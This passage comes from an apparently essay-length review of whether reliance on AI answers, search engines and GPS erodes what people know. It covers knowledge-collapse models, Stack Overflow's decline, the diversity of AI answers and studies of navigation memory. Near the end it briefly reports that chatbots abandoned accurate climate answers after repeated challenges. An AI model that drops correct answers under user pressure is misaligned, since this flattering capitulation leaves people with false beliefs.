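Capping accuracy seems a poor remedy once false answers are taken into account. People in the model know exactly how precise the AI is and give its advice the right weight, so noise makes the advice less useful but doesn't mislead them. Real users accept AI answers largely as given, so a cap would leave them with more false beliefs. Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer has a reason to make its own product worse, and that countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on a joint cap. They prefer the other remedy, better pooling, which has neither problem.

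### How cheap answers could crowd out rare knowledge

In Peterson's model, society's picture of the world gets worse even though no individual AI answer is false. The model represents what there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped distribution, with common views in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to learn in the traditional way, learn from AI or not learn at all. Traditional learning, such as working in an archive, draws a sample from the whole distribution. AI is cheaper, but it draws only from the middle, by default within 0.75 standard deviations of the average.

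The 100 most recent samples make up the public's picture of the subject. People earn more when their sample brings this picture closer to the truth. Rare knowledge should therefore become more valuable as others neglect it, which gives some people a reason to find it. Peterson wanted to know when that incentive would be strong enough.

The model measures the gap between the public picture and the truth by Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The distance ended up at 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than traditional learning, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half price. This gap was smaller when people quickly noticed that rare knowledge had become valuable, and minimal when the AI covered a wider range, out to two standard deviations.

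These figures also depend on the assumption that every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public picture to be the full range of what there is to know and searches only within it. Without that turnover, the tails still get thinner, but the loss doesn't keep growing. Peterson suggests that AI systems could have the same effect as new generations, for example when someone reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited sources.

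Acemoglu and colleagues model how much a community knows, while Peterson models how much of the range of knowledge it covers. A narrow range of true answers can mislead people. Someone who asks a chatbot what causes a symptom and gets the five most common causes may conclude that there are no others. Peterson argues that information in an archive is useless if everyone thinks looking for it is too hard or not worthwhile. If the stock includes only records that people could realistically find, rare knowledge can drop out of it even though the documents survive.

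Experiments on language models have produced losses of both kinds. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained a simple model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, trained a second model on text that the first had produced, and so on. After twelve generations, the training text kept only a fifth of its original rarer words. It kept about half when 10% of each generation's text was fresh human writing, and 86% when 50% was.

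Le also considers a world that changes, where even a perfect copy goes out of date. With perfect copying, the share of facts that a long series of models gets right settles at

*q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − *u*)),

where φ is the share of facts that fresh human writing supplies in each generation and *u* is the share that change. Suppose a tenth of the facts change each time. If fresh writing supplies 20% of them, the models end up right about 71%, and if it supplies only 5%, they end up right about 34%. Someone has to keep finding things out, and people have less reason to do so when they can ask a model.

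The supply of fresh writing would be hard to protect by filtering out machine-written text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article without its help. No AI detector would flag the article, but its substance is the chatbot's answer. Writers who all rely on Google's top results also produce articles that repeat existing answers, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

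### What has happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow is the best-documented case of people sharing less of what they learn. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million questions about 30 programming languages and found that by November 2025, people were posting about 80% fewer questions than the earlier trend predicted. Han and colleagues note that Reddit, where people mainly go to socialise, had no comparable decline.

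The loss may matter less than it seems if the missing questions were easy. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total to 6.7%, and advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Programmers had asked many of the basic questions before, and another explanation of how to write a loop adds nothing to the stock if each truth is counted only once.

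But those figures are shares of a much smaller total. Of every 100 questions the old trend predicted, about 15 would have been advanced. If only 20 now arrive, about 11 are advanced. This is a rough estimate, because the 80% fall is for all 30 languages together, but it suggests Stack Overflow has lost hard questions as well as easy ones. Han and colleagues also worry about the loss of easy questions, because these gave beginners a way into the subject. If fewer beginners become experts, fewer people will be able to answer the hard questions later.

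AI may not fully explain the decline of a smaller forum for developers who work with Ethereum, a blockchain platform. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions there fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the typical wait for a first answer rose from about three hours to nearly thirteen. The remaining questions did not shift towards harder tasks. The share of accepted answers that came from experienced members, those with a reputation score of 10,000 or more, had already fallen from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect.

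Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be reasoning as much as before, but in private chats and company wikis. If so, programmers may know as much as ever, but fewer of their solutions would be public, and a stranger with the same problem cannot find a solution that exists only in someone else's chat history. The AI company might train its next model on that conversation, and strangers could then get the solution by asking the model, but they would have no public page to check it against.

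People are adding to Stack Overflow's archive more slowly, but none of this shows that the stock has shrunk. The archive held about 60 million questions and answers by January 2026, and a fall in new questions doesn't remove any of them. In programming, the slowdown could become a real loss fairly soon, because software changes quickly and a correct answer from 2019 may no longer work.

The evidence about Wikipedia is thinner. Lyu and others (2025), cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) model an archive that grows as people contribute and editors let in AI text, and shrinks as material goes out of date. In their fits of the model to Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release, AI additions rose and human contributions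 fell.

That finding is an inference from a fitted model, not a count of who wrote which article. If it is right, Wikipedia could keep growing while people write less of it. Its size would then be a poor guide to the shared stock of knowledge, which grows only if the additions are true and new.

### How varied AI answers are

Peterson's model assumes that AI answers cover a narrower range than other sources. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested this with 27 language models and 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They inserted each topic into 200 requests adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. They then used AI to split the answers into about 70 million claims and group those that meant the same thing.

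Their measure of variety comes from ecology, where researchers use it to describe how many species live in a habitat. It is called Hill–Shannon diversity:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*, and Σ means adding up over all groups. If the answers contain four different, equally common claims, *D* is 4. If one claim makes up 85% of all claims and the other three make up 5% each, *D* is only about 1.8, because a reader would mostly see the same claim.

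Wright and colleagues applied the same measure to the top Google results for each topic. They estimated an average diversity of about 940 for models that answered from memory, 1,600 for models that drew on web pages, 2,330 for the first 20 search results and 3,110 for the first 40. GPT-5 was the most varied model at 2,621, which is comparable to the first 20 search results but about 16% below the first 40. The search figures are probably too low, because the researchers sampled search results less thoroughly.

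Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in three of the four families tested, which counts against a steady decline in variety. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may be more varied still. However, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so tend to repeat the most likely claims.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer truths, because *D* counts false claims along with true ones. A model that invented a new detail every time would score very high, and some of the variety in search results must be error. Hardly anyone reads forty search results, and a person who would have opened two might see a wider range of claims in one long AI answer.

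The measure is more informative about a whole population. If a million people ask about the same event and most of them see the same few claims, the other claims are less likely to reach anyone. The loss may also mainly affect certain places. Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly better for five of the eight countries, and the local-language articles significantly better for none.

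An overall score can't show which ideas drop out. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compares which solutions to climate change are prominent in models before and after the later stages of training, when developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. It concludes that models specialised in a subject can help to preserve a broader range of solutions.

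People's browsing shows little sign of narrowing so far. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in records of Americans' web use from 2019 to 2024 that people visited more different websites after they began using chatbots. In a separate group of 226 people observed in 2025, chatbots sent users to a wider spread of websites than search engines did.

This may not last if chatbots replace search, because people in the study mostly used chatbots alongside it. Only about 8% of the chatbot users' browsing sessions included a chatbot, and most of those also included a search engine. Sessions with a chatbot and no search engine covered about six websites on average, compared with 17 for sessions with search alone. People may also take up chatbots when they start a big project, which would send them to more websites anyway.

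### When AI adds to the stock

Kallel and El Louadi's strongest objection to the collapse model is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has given biologists many structures and hypotheses that anyone can use. They also argue that AI can make human effort more productive, for instance by helping a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can follow. In the model's terms, that would raise λ even as *e* falls.

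In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues add a fixed amount of AI-made knowledge to the stock in every period, so the stock never falls to zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers the stock if the AI's own contribution stays the same. But if advances in AI improve both the advice and the discoveries, the stock could rise or fall. To keep the stock at 2 in the numerical example, AI would have to produce about 98% of the general knowledge that people used to produce. If effort were less elastic, AI would have to replace far less.

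Nobody has measured that elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary a lot between occupations. Doctors and lawyers need licences and can face lawsuits, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because AI gives good answers. Someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work has no such reason to keep learning. People might also spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they find. Kallel and El Louadi say the argument for collapse would fail if this turned out to be common.

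AI can add to the shared stock of knowledge most reliably where a computer or a person can easily check the result. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2022 search for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2-by-2 grids ordinarily takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, which gives a method for 4-by-4 grids with 49. Researchers at DeepMind used an AI system to find a method with 47, for a kind of arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. Anyone can check that method by multiplying everything out. AI has become far better at mathematics since then, so the stock now gains much more from it than this example suggests.

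It is less clear how much a discovery like this adds to what people know. The stock gains a truth, but if a thousand people in a population of a billion learn it, the average person's knowledge rises by a millionth of a truth. Far more people could learn only that 47 multiplications are enough, but they would know this without understanding it, because the method is a long list of sums and products that doesn't show why it works.

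A computer-checked proof that no human has read is a more extreme case than Dr. N.'s forgotten paper, because she at least knew her own result. The proof belongs in the stock if people can find it and use it, but it has not yet made anyone more knowledgeable. People can also benefit from a discovery without learning anything, as when their software runs faster or a doctor prescribes a better drug. They learn the result only if it is taught to them, though a chatbot might do some of that teaching by explaining it to people who could never have followed the original.

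### Which combinations are possible

The stock and people's knowledgeability can move together or in opposite directions.

| Stock | Knowledgeability | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | AI helps make discoveries and explains things to people who would otherwise have had no opinion, with few errors |
| Up | Down | Discoveries fill the archives while people replace good sources with worse ones and believe the false answers |
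| Down | Down | People stop finding things out and sharing them, AI answers go out of date, and users go on believing them |
| Down | Up | Common truths reach nearly everyone while rare ones drop out of use |

The last combination can arise among the four people who each knew three of five truths. If all four learn truths 1 to 4 and everyone forgets truth 5, the union falls from five to four while the average rises from three to four. Peterson's worry about rare knowledge could come true in this way even as people knew more on average.

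Both upper rows are realistic, because AI is already adding discoveries to the stock. Which one applies depends on how accurate AI answers are and what sources they replace. The lower rows apply only if losses outweigh those discoveries. The decline of Stack Overflow makes such losses conceivable in a fast-changing field like programming, but nobody has shown that they have happened there, let alone across knowledge as a whole.

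The argument about AI answers therefore doesn't need the stock to stay constant, though a shrinking stock would make people's errors harder to correct.

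## What search engines and maps did to what people know

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers a king the art of writing as an aid to memory. The king replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop using their memories, and that they will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. The magazine Nautilus points out that this complaint survives only because Plato wrote it down. In 2008 the journalist Nicholas Carr made a similar complaint about the internet in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that he could no longer get absorbed in a long book, and he blamed years of skimming web pages. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal and that the long-term experiments had not yet been done.

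Psychologists have since run many short experiments, but hardly any long ones, on cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work of a task. They have tested both of the king's predictions, that people would remember less and that they would overrate what they knew. The argument about AI answers concerns people taking in falsehoods while the shared stock of knowledge stays intact, which the king didn't mention. To compare search engines and maps with AI, we need to know what people stopped remembering, whether they picked up false beliefs, and whether the shared stock got worse.

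### Remembering where to look

The best-known test of the king's claim about memory is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one of its four experiments, people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. When they later wrote down all the statements they could remember, the group that expected erasure listed about 12, and the other group listed about 8.

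In another experiment, people saw which of six folders the computer had saved each statement in. They remembered the right folder for about half of the statements but recalled only about a quarter of the statements themselves. Sparrow and colleagues took this as a sign that people remember where to find a fact better than the fact itself. The comparison was not quite fair, though, because people had to recall the statements unprompted, whereas the question about the folder reminded them of the statement and gave them a one in six chance of guessing correctly.

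The British Psychological Society also pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet, and that people might have forgotten as much if they had written the statements in a notebook or told them to a friend. If so, the study supports the king's complaint about writing as much as it supports Carr's complaint about Google.

One of the four experiments did not replicate when a team led by Colin Camerer repeated it in 2018. Sparrow and colleagues had asked people hard trivia questions and then timed them as they named the colours of printed words. People were slower with words such as "Google" than with ordinary brand names, which suggested that a hard question makes people think of search engines. Camerer's team repeated one experiment from each of 21 social science papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and eight did not replicate.

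The team did not repeat the experiment on saving and erasing, so that result has to be judged separately. Schooler and Storm (2021) repeated that experiment and found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the computer to save it.

Later reviews support the general finding. Cash and colleagues cite considerable evidence that people are less likely to remember information if they can rely on an outside store while learning it, at least partly because they put in less effort. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) describes a study in which people who photographed objects in a museum remembered them less well afterwards. Lauren Richmond, a psychologist who has reviewed this research, gives the example of someone who leaves their shopping list at home and is worse off than if they had planned to remember the items.

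The king was right that people remember less of what they expect to find again. But forgetting a fact does less damage than believing something false, because it leaves them with no opinion, and they can look the fact up again if they remember that it exists. Storing information on a screen may even help. Sam Gilbert, a neuroscientist at University College London, told Nautilus that it can free up space in the mind for other information.

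These experiments can't show whether a whole population came to remember less. The Pew Research Center asked Americans similar questions about public affairs in 1989 and 2007, before and after web search became common. The share who could name the vice president fell from 74% to 69%, while the share who knew which party controlled the House of Representatives rose from 68% to 76%. Pew concluded that knowledge had changed little overall. Much else changed in those years, and few people could search the web on a phone by 2007, but a general collapse of memory for facts would probably have shown up in the results.

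### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

The king's other prediction has held up better. *What is Google Doing to Us?* (Carter and Gordon, 2017) describes nine experiments by the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015). In the basic version, some people searched the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain things in subjects unrelated to those searches, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The searchers rated themselves roughly half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

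The effect remained when both groups spent the same time and read the same content. Other experiments in the set ruled out that searching makes people more confident about everything, or that searchers were counting what they could look up as part of what they knew. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) repeated the work in four experiments and also found that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

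Adrian Ward's *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021) reports eight experiments that found something similar with plain facts. People answered general knowledge questions either unaided or with Google. The Google users then thought more highly of their own memory and predicted, too optimistically, that they would do better on another quiz without the internet. The effect disappeared when Ward made Google take 25 seconds to respond, or when people had to write down their own answer before searching. Ward's explanation is that a search is now so quick that finding an answer feels much like remembering it, whereas waiting for the answer, or being unable to write one down, reminds people that they didn't know it.

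The philosophers Carter and Gordon suggest that people may not always be wrong to count information stored outside their heads as their own knowledge. They draw on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, which holds that something outside the head can be part of a person's thinking if it does the same job as something inside. On this view, someone who stores everything in a phone and consults it as readily as others consult their memories really does remember what is in the phone, and is right to count it as their own knowledge.

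This reply works for some cases but not for Ward's. His participants predicted how they would do without the internet, and they could be wrong about that whether or not the internet counts as part of the mind. The reply doesn't help much with the other experiments either, because the searchers overrated their ability to explain things they had never looked up. Carter and Gordon themselves compare the worry to the story of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman who bought slaves to memorise epic poetry and then considered himself cultured.

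People who overestimate their own knowledge hold a false belief about themselves. That one belief can do disproportionate harm, because people who think they already know something see no need to check it. None of these studies followed people for years, so nobody knows whether regular searchers stay overconfident or become less so after doing badly on a test.

The philosopher Michael Lynch raised a broader worry in *The Internet of Us* (2016). He calls what people get from a quick search "Google-knowing" and accepts that it can be real knowledge, much like taking a reliable person's word. But he distinguishes it from being able to give reasons for a belief and from understanding why something is so. He imagines a society where everyone has a brain implant that supplies any fact on demand. If the network failed, people who had relied on it for everything would be almost helpless, because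 they would have lost the habit of finding things out in other ways.

Lynch argues that Google-knowing is so easy that it may crowd out slower ways of knowing. The experiments on overconfidence give him some support, since people who mistake a search result for their own understanding have little reason to work at understanding. But the experiments don't show any crowding out, which would be hard to measure. Lynch's subtitle is *Knowing More and Understanding Less in the Age of Big Data*, and both could happen at once. Tomas, who worked out how tides behave, would still understand them better than Lena even if she had a search engine and twice as many facts.

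### False beliefs from searching

In the British trials on political information, people who searched the web ended up better informed, at least on well-covered subjects such as immigration and climate change. Forgetting and overconfidence don't show that search engines gave people many false beliefs about the world.

Searching can also make things worse. Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to judge recent news articles, some of them false, and encouraged some people to search online before deciding. Those who searched were about a fifth more likely to believe a false article. The harm was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. When a false story is new, the sites that repeat it may be almost the only ones that mention it, so someone who checks finds what looks like confirmation. The two results are consistent if searching helps people when good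 pages exist and misleads them otherwise.

An outside store can also give someone a false memory. In a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo, which Frankel describes, people typed out a list of words to help them remember it, and the researchers secretly added a word to the typed list. People were highly confident that the extra word had been there from the start. Of these memory experiments, this one comes closest to testing a mixed source, but it shows only that such false memories can happen. The researchers altered the list deliberately, which is unlikely to happen to most people's notes.

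Nobody seems to have compared the total number of false beliefs people have taken from search results with the number of true ones. We also don't know how many false beliefs people would otherwise have picked up from neighbours and newspapers.

The stock of knowledge almost certainly gained, because search engines brought old records like Dr. N.'s forgotten paper within easy reach.

A more specific worry was that search would narrow what people used. The sociologist James Evans (2008) found that as journals put more of their back issues online, scholars cited more recent articles and concentrated on fewer of them. But Vincent Larivière and colleagues (2009) examined more than a century of citations and found that they were becoming less concentrated. The question is therefore unsettled even for scholars, who leave unusually good records of what they read, and there is less evidence about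 everyone else.

### Paper maps and turn-by-turn directions

Paper maps leave much more work to the user than satellite navigation does. A paper map shows a whole district at once, while a device that gives arrows or short spoken commands supplies only the next step. People using a paper map have to keep checking it against the streets around them, and *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* notes that this checking largely disappears with such a device.

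A map can also teach people about places they have never been. *Does viewing a top-down map facilitate spatial learning from navigation* cites an experiment in which people who had only looked at a labelled map judged directions about as accurately as people who had also moved through the place. Someone who knows how the streets fit together, and not just a sequence of turns, can work out a new route when a bridge is closed.

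Researchers have tested what people learn from maps and from spoken directions by having them travel a route and then asking about it. *Smartphones and Cognition* describes an early experiment by Burnett and Lee in which experienced drivers drove through a virtual neighbourhood. Half of them studied a map for as long as they liked and then found their own way. The others saw the map for only 20 seconds and then followed spoken directions. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) lists this among several studies in which people with guidance learned less about the route. The extra time with the map may explain some of the difference, though in ordinary life people who rely on directions don't usually study the map first either.

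Later experiments compared satellite navigation (GPS) with having no device at all:

- Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk six routes. Those with GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route than people whom an experimenter had shown the way once.
- In *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, 21 people drove a route, ten with a GPS display and eleven with brief spoken directions from the experimenter. When they drove it again without help, the GPS group took the correct action at 71% of intersections and the other group at 84%.

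That 13-point gap would add up over a journey. If each intersection were independent, the GPS group would have about an 18% chance of getting through five in a row without a mistake, compared with 42% for the others.

These studies are better evidence of cause than most, because the researchers controlled which aid people used. Their findings apply only to the route people followed. People who let a device guide them along a street learn less about that street, just as people who expected the computer to save their trivia learned less of it.

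Two experiments from 2026 complicate even this. In *Do mobile maps help or hinder?* (Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant, 2026), 45 people walked through an unfamiliar part of a city three times in a week, using a mobile map on some routes but not on others. With the map, they learned the landmarks more slowly at first, but they were better at pointing to places they couldn't see and at retracing the route backwards. The map made no difference to how well they judged distances. On the routes without a map they followed an experimenter, so they had no more decisions to make than with one. People seem to learn from the overview that a phone map gives along with the next step.

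*Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility* (Savino, de Bellis and colleagues, 2026) tested 195 people on foot, comparing phones that showed only the route on a map with phones that also told people when to turn. It found no significant difference in wrong turns, in how often people looked at the phone, or in how well they could draw the route afterwards. If the overview is what matters, people with only the map should have learned more, but the turn-by-turn group also had a map on the screen, which may explain the result. The contrast between maps and directions is sharper for a driver who only hears a voice.

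The wording of the directions may matter too. Gramann, Hoepner and Karrer-Gauss (2017) found that drivers in a simulator learned more about their surroundings, without trying to, when the directions included information about the landmarks they were passing (*Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*).

### Years of using GPS

Failing to learn one route matters little to someone who can always check the device again. The more serious claim is that years of GPS use make people worse at finding their way without it, but nearly all the evidence is correlational.

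In the study people cite most, Dahmani and Bohbot recruited 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated how many hours each had used GPS in their life. The drivers learned their way around virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform, with mountains and other landmarks in view. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which path in each pair hid an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Drivers who had learned where the objects lay in relation to the landmarks could still find them, but those who had memorised "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go wrong.

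Drivers with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks in the other maze (a correlation of −.26) and drew poorer maps of it (−.22). Three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more in map drawing (−.52) and in one part of the test with the pyramids (−.68).

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline. They reason that if people had turned to GPS because they were bad at finding their way, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction lower, and they did not. But these ratings did not reliably reflect ability in the same study. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated their sense of direction highly learned faster but made more mistakes when the paths changed. A person could therefore use GPS because they were a poor navigator and still think their sense of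 direction was fine.

The follow-up was also very small, with only 13 participants, who chose how much to use GPS. More hours of GPS use were associated with a significant decline on only three of the eleven measures. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against drawing strong conclusions. The follow-up justifies a larger study, but people often describe it as if it were conclusive.

The most thorough review, *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), covers 23 studies and pools the results of 18. The table gives the number of studies in which GPS use was associated with better results, worse results or neither. One study of sense of direction counts twice because its results were mixed.

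| What researchers measured | Experiments (better / worse / no difference) | Other studies (better / worse / no difference) | Pooled correlation with GPS use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place | 2 / 2 / 2 | 0 / 5 / 0 | −.18 |
| Finding the way | 6 / 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 0 | .07 (could easily be chance) |
| Self-rated sense of direction | None | 1 / 9 / 2 | −.25 |

On balance, the experiments suggest that GPS users learn less about a place. The results are evenly split, but the two experiments that favour GPS are weak. In one, people could still use the device during the test. In the other, GPS users did better on only one of several measures. The evidence from experiments is less consistent than that from the correlational studies, which all suggest that GPS users learn less.

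The pooled correlations are small. A correlation of −.18 means that differences in GPS use are associated with about 3% of the variation in how well people know a place. Miola and colleagues combined experiments with surveys to get this figure, so we can't use it to estimate how much GPS use causes people to know less. They rated about 70% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. They also think the influence probably runs both ways, with poor navigators using GPS more and getting less practice as a result.

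Several other findings suggest that differences in who chooses to use GPS explain a good part of the link. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who depend on GPS also tend to be more anxious about getting lost and less inclined to explore. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* reports that older drivers who used GPS rated their own sense of direction lower but did no worse on tests. A study by Yavuz and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Playing video games linked to enhanced wayfinding abilities*, found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation skill.

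Ying, Dong and Fabrikant studied expert navigators in *How Do In-Car Navigation Aids Impair Expert Navigators’ Spatial Learning Ability?* They showed 24 Beijing taxi drivers videos of a drive through an unfamiliar city. The 13 who kept their navigation on constantly in their own driving learned less from the videos than the 11 who used it only when necessary. Both groups looked at similar things, but the constant users seemed to have more trouble memorizing them. The groups had similar experience and rated their sense of direction similarly. However, the drivers had chosen their own habits, and those who had trouble remembering streets had more reason to leave the device on.

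The effect may also depend on how a person navigates. *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy* (Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant, 2026) found that habitual users learned routes less well only if they tended to navigate by picturing a map. They may have had more skill to lose, but this finding too is a correlation.

Some philosophers object to calling any of this a loss of skill. *Being where?* argues that researchers wrongly treat finding one's way as something that happens inside the head, when it has always involved people, places and tools together. A driver may get around better with a phone than without one, and most of the wayfinding experiments in Miola and colleagues' review support this. The objection is fair when applied to getting to places, but it has less force when applied to knowledge, because a driver can reach a destination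 without any idea of where they are.

### When the map is wrong

In December 2012, police in the Australian state of Victoria warned motorists not to rely on Apple's new map application to reach the city of Mildura. The application placed the city about 70 kilometres from its real position, in the middle of a desert national park where the temperature can reach 46°C. Several drivers had followed the directions and got stuck there, some for up to 24 hours without food or water. The mistake seems to have come from an official list of place names, which had one entry for the city and another for the centre of the much larger district with the same name.

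The case closely fits the argument about AI answers. Road signs and old atlases still gave Mildura's correct location, so the stock of knowledge had lost nothing, but the drivers believed something false. They accepted the directions because the app had presumably been right about everywhere else they had been. Everyone who asked got the same wrong answer, and Apple could correct it for all of them at once.

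The drivers also found out fairly quickly that the directions were wrong, because they could see they were on a desert track and not in a city. People test directions by following them, which isn't true of many other kinds of information. A false belief about a route is therefore usually short-lived, even when acting on it is dangerous.

Such accidents have happened outside Mildura too. Allen Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, collected 158 news reports of serious incidents involving navigation devices. In many, the device had no information that a road was unsuitable. News reports can't show how common such incidents are, because safe trips don't make the news. People also got lost before satellite navigation, and the reports don't show whether those with paper maps got into less trouble.

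The laboratory studies also don't show how many lasting false beliefs people get from navigation devices. When someone points in the wrong direction or draws a street in the wrong place, the tests usually don't show whether they are confidently mistaken or guessing.

The stock of geographical knowledge has grown greatly. Anyone with a phone can find a street in a city they will never visit, and volunteers have mapped places that commercial publishers ignored. But some knowledge of how to get around was never on a map. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the Inuit of northern Canada, who traditionally find their way by the wind, the stars and the patterns of snowdrifts. The most direct route on a GPS device is seldom the best one there, because it doesn't account for whether the ice or terrain is safe. A traveller who has no other way to navigate is in serious danger if the device breaks.

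Mokyr noted that unwritten skills like this can vanish. If young hunters stop learning it, the stock of knowledge shrinks, however good the satellite maps are. GPS is plausibly reducing the stock itself in this case, but Dahmani and Bohbot give no figures for how much of this knowledge has been lost, and GPS would not be the only cause.

### General mental decline

The broadest fear was that relying on devices would damage people's minds in general. Carr suspected something like this, and in 2012 the phrase "digital dementia" became popular. Gilbert told Nautilus that the evidence for it is extremely weak. Some studies that followed older adults for up to two decades found that people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. These are also correlations, and healthy people may find it easier to take up computers, but the findings don't support the fear.

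Gilbert also thinks the long trial that could settle the matter would be unethical, since researchers would have to deny some people a common technology. It is probably too late to compare a whole generation of search engine and GPS users with similar people who never had them.

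## Whether dependence on chatbots differs from earlier dependence

People learned much of what they know from sources they never checked, such as teachers, newspapers, maps and search results. Premise 4 of the argument about AI answers is that these sources were less likely than chatbots to leave people with false beliefs they could not spot. If a chatbot is just another such source, switching to one need not make anyone know less.

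### Relying on experts

Epistemic dependence is philosophers' term for relying on a person, record or device for beliefs that one cannot or does not check oneself. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that such dependence is often rational and that nobody can avoid it. Without evidence of his own, he believed that smoking causes lung cancer, that relativity physics is correct, and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

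Hardwig argues that a layperson has good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to think an expert does. The layperson's reasons concern the expert, such as her years of studying the question. They add nothing to the evidence for the claim, which the layperson may be unable to follow, let alone collect. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and suspected that he could never assess the case for relativity. If beliefs held on an expert's word were irrational, he points out, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

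Hardwig thinks people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask others, but is then relying on them instead. Hardwig allows exceptions, because an expert may be lying, biased or protecting colleagues, and a fraud may fool even a careful layperson. When the best experts disagree, he thinks laypeople should have no opinion unless they have to choose.

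Experts depend on each other just as heavily. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the team knows the result and no single member does. The second option is close to Bird's view of the scientific community.

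So depending on a chatbot is not in itself a loss. But Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on each other has to end with somebody who has the evidence. When Priya asks when the Treaty of Versailles came into force, the chain runs through the chatbot to historians and official records. When Oskar asks about his village chapel, the chatbot may just produce a plausible year, in which case the chain stops there and he can't tell. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's point and note that people may come to rely on AI systems that get their information from other AI systems. That would make it even harder to see where a chain ends.

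Hardwig also thinks that a layperson with an objection should let the expert judge it. This works because a competent expert accepts good objections and rejects bad ones. The chatbots that dropped accurate answers about climate change after repeated challenges accepted bad objections, which in effect left the decision to the person who knew less.

### Whether information within reach counts as known

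If people already know whatever they can look up, relying on a device can hardly make them know less. The extended mind thesis implies something like this for some devices. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, support it with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to write down everything he learns. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga, who also wants to go, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

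Four features make the case convincing, in their view:

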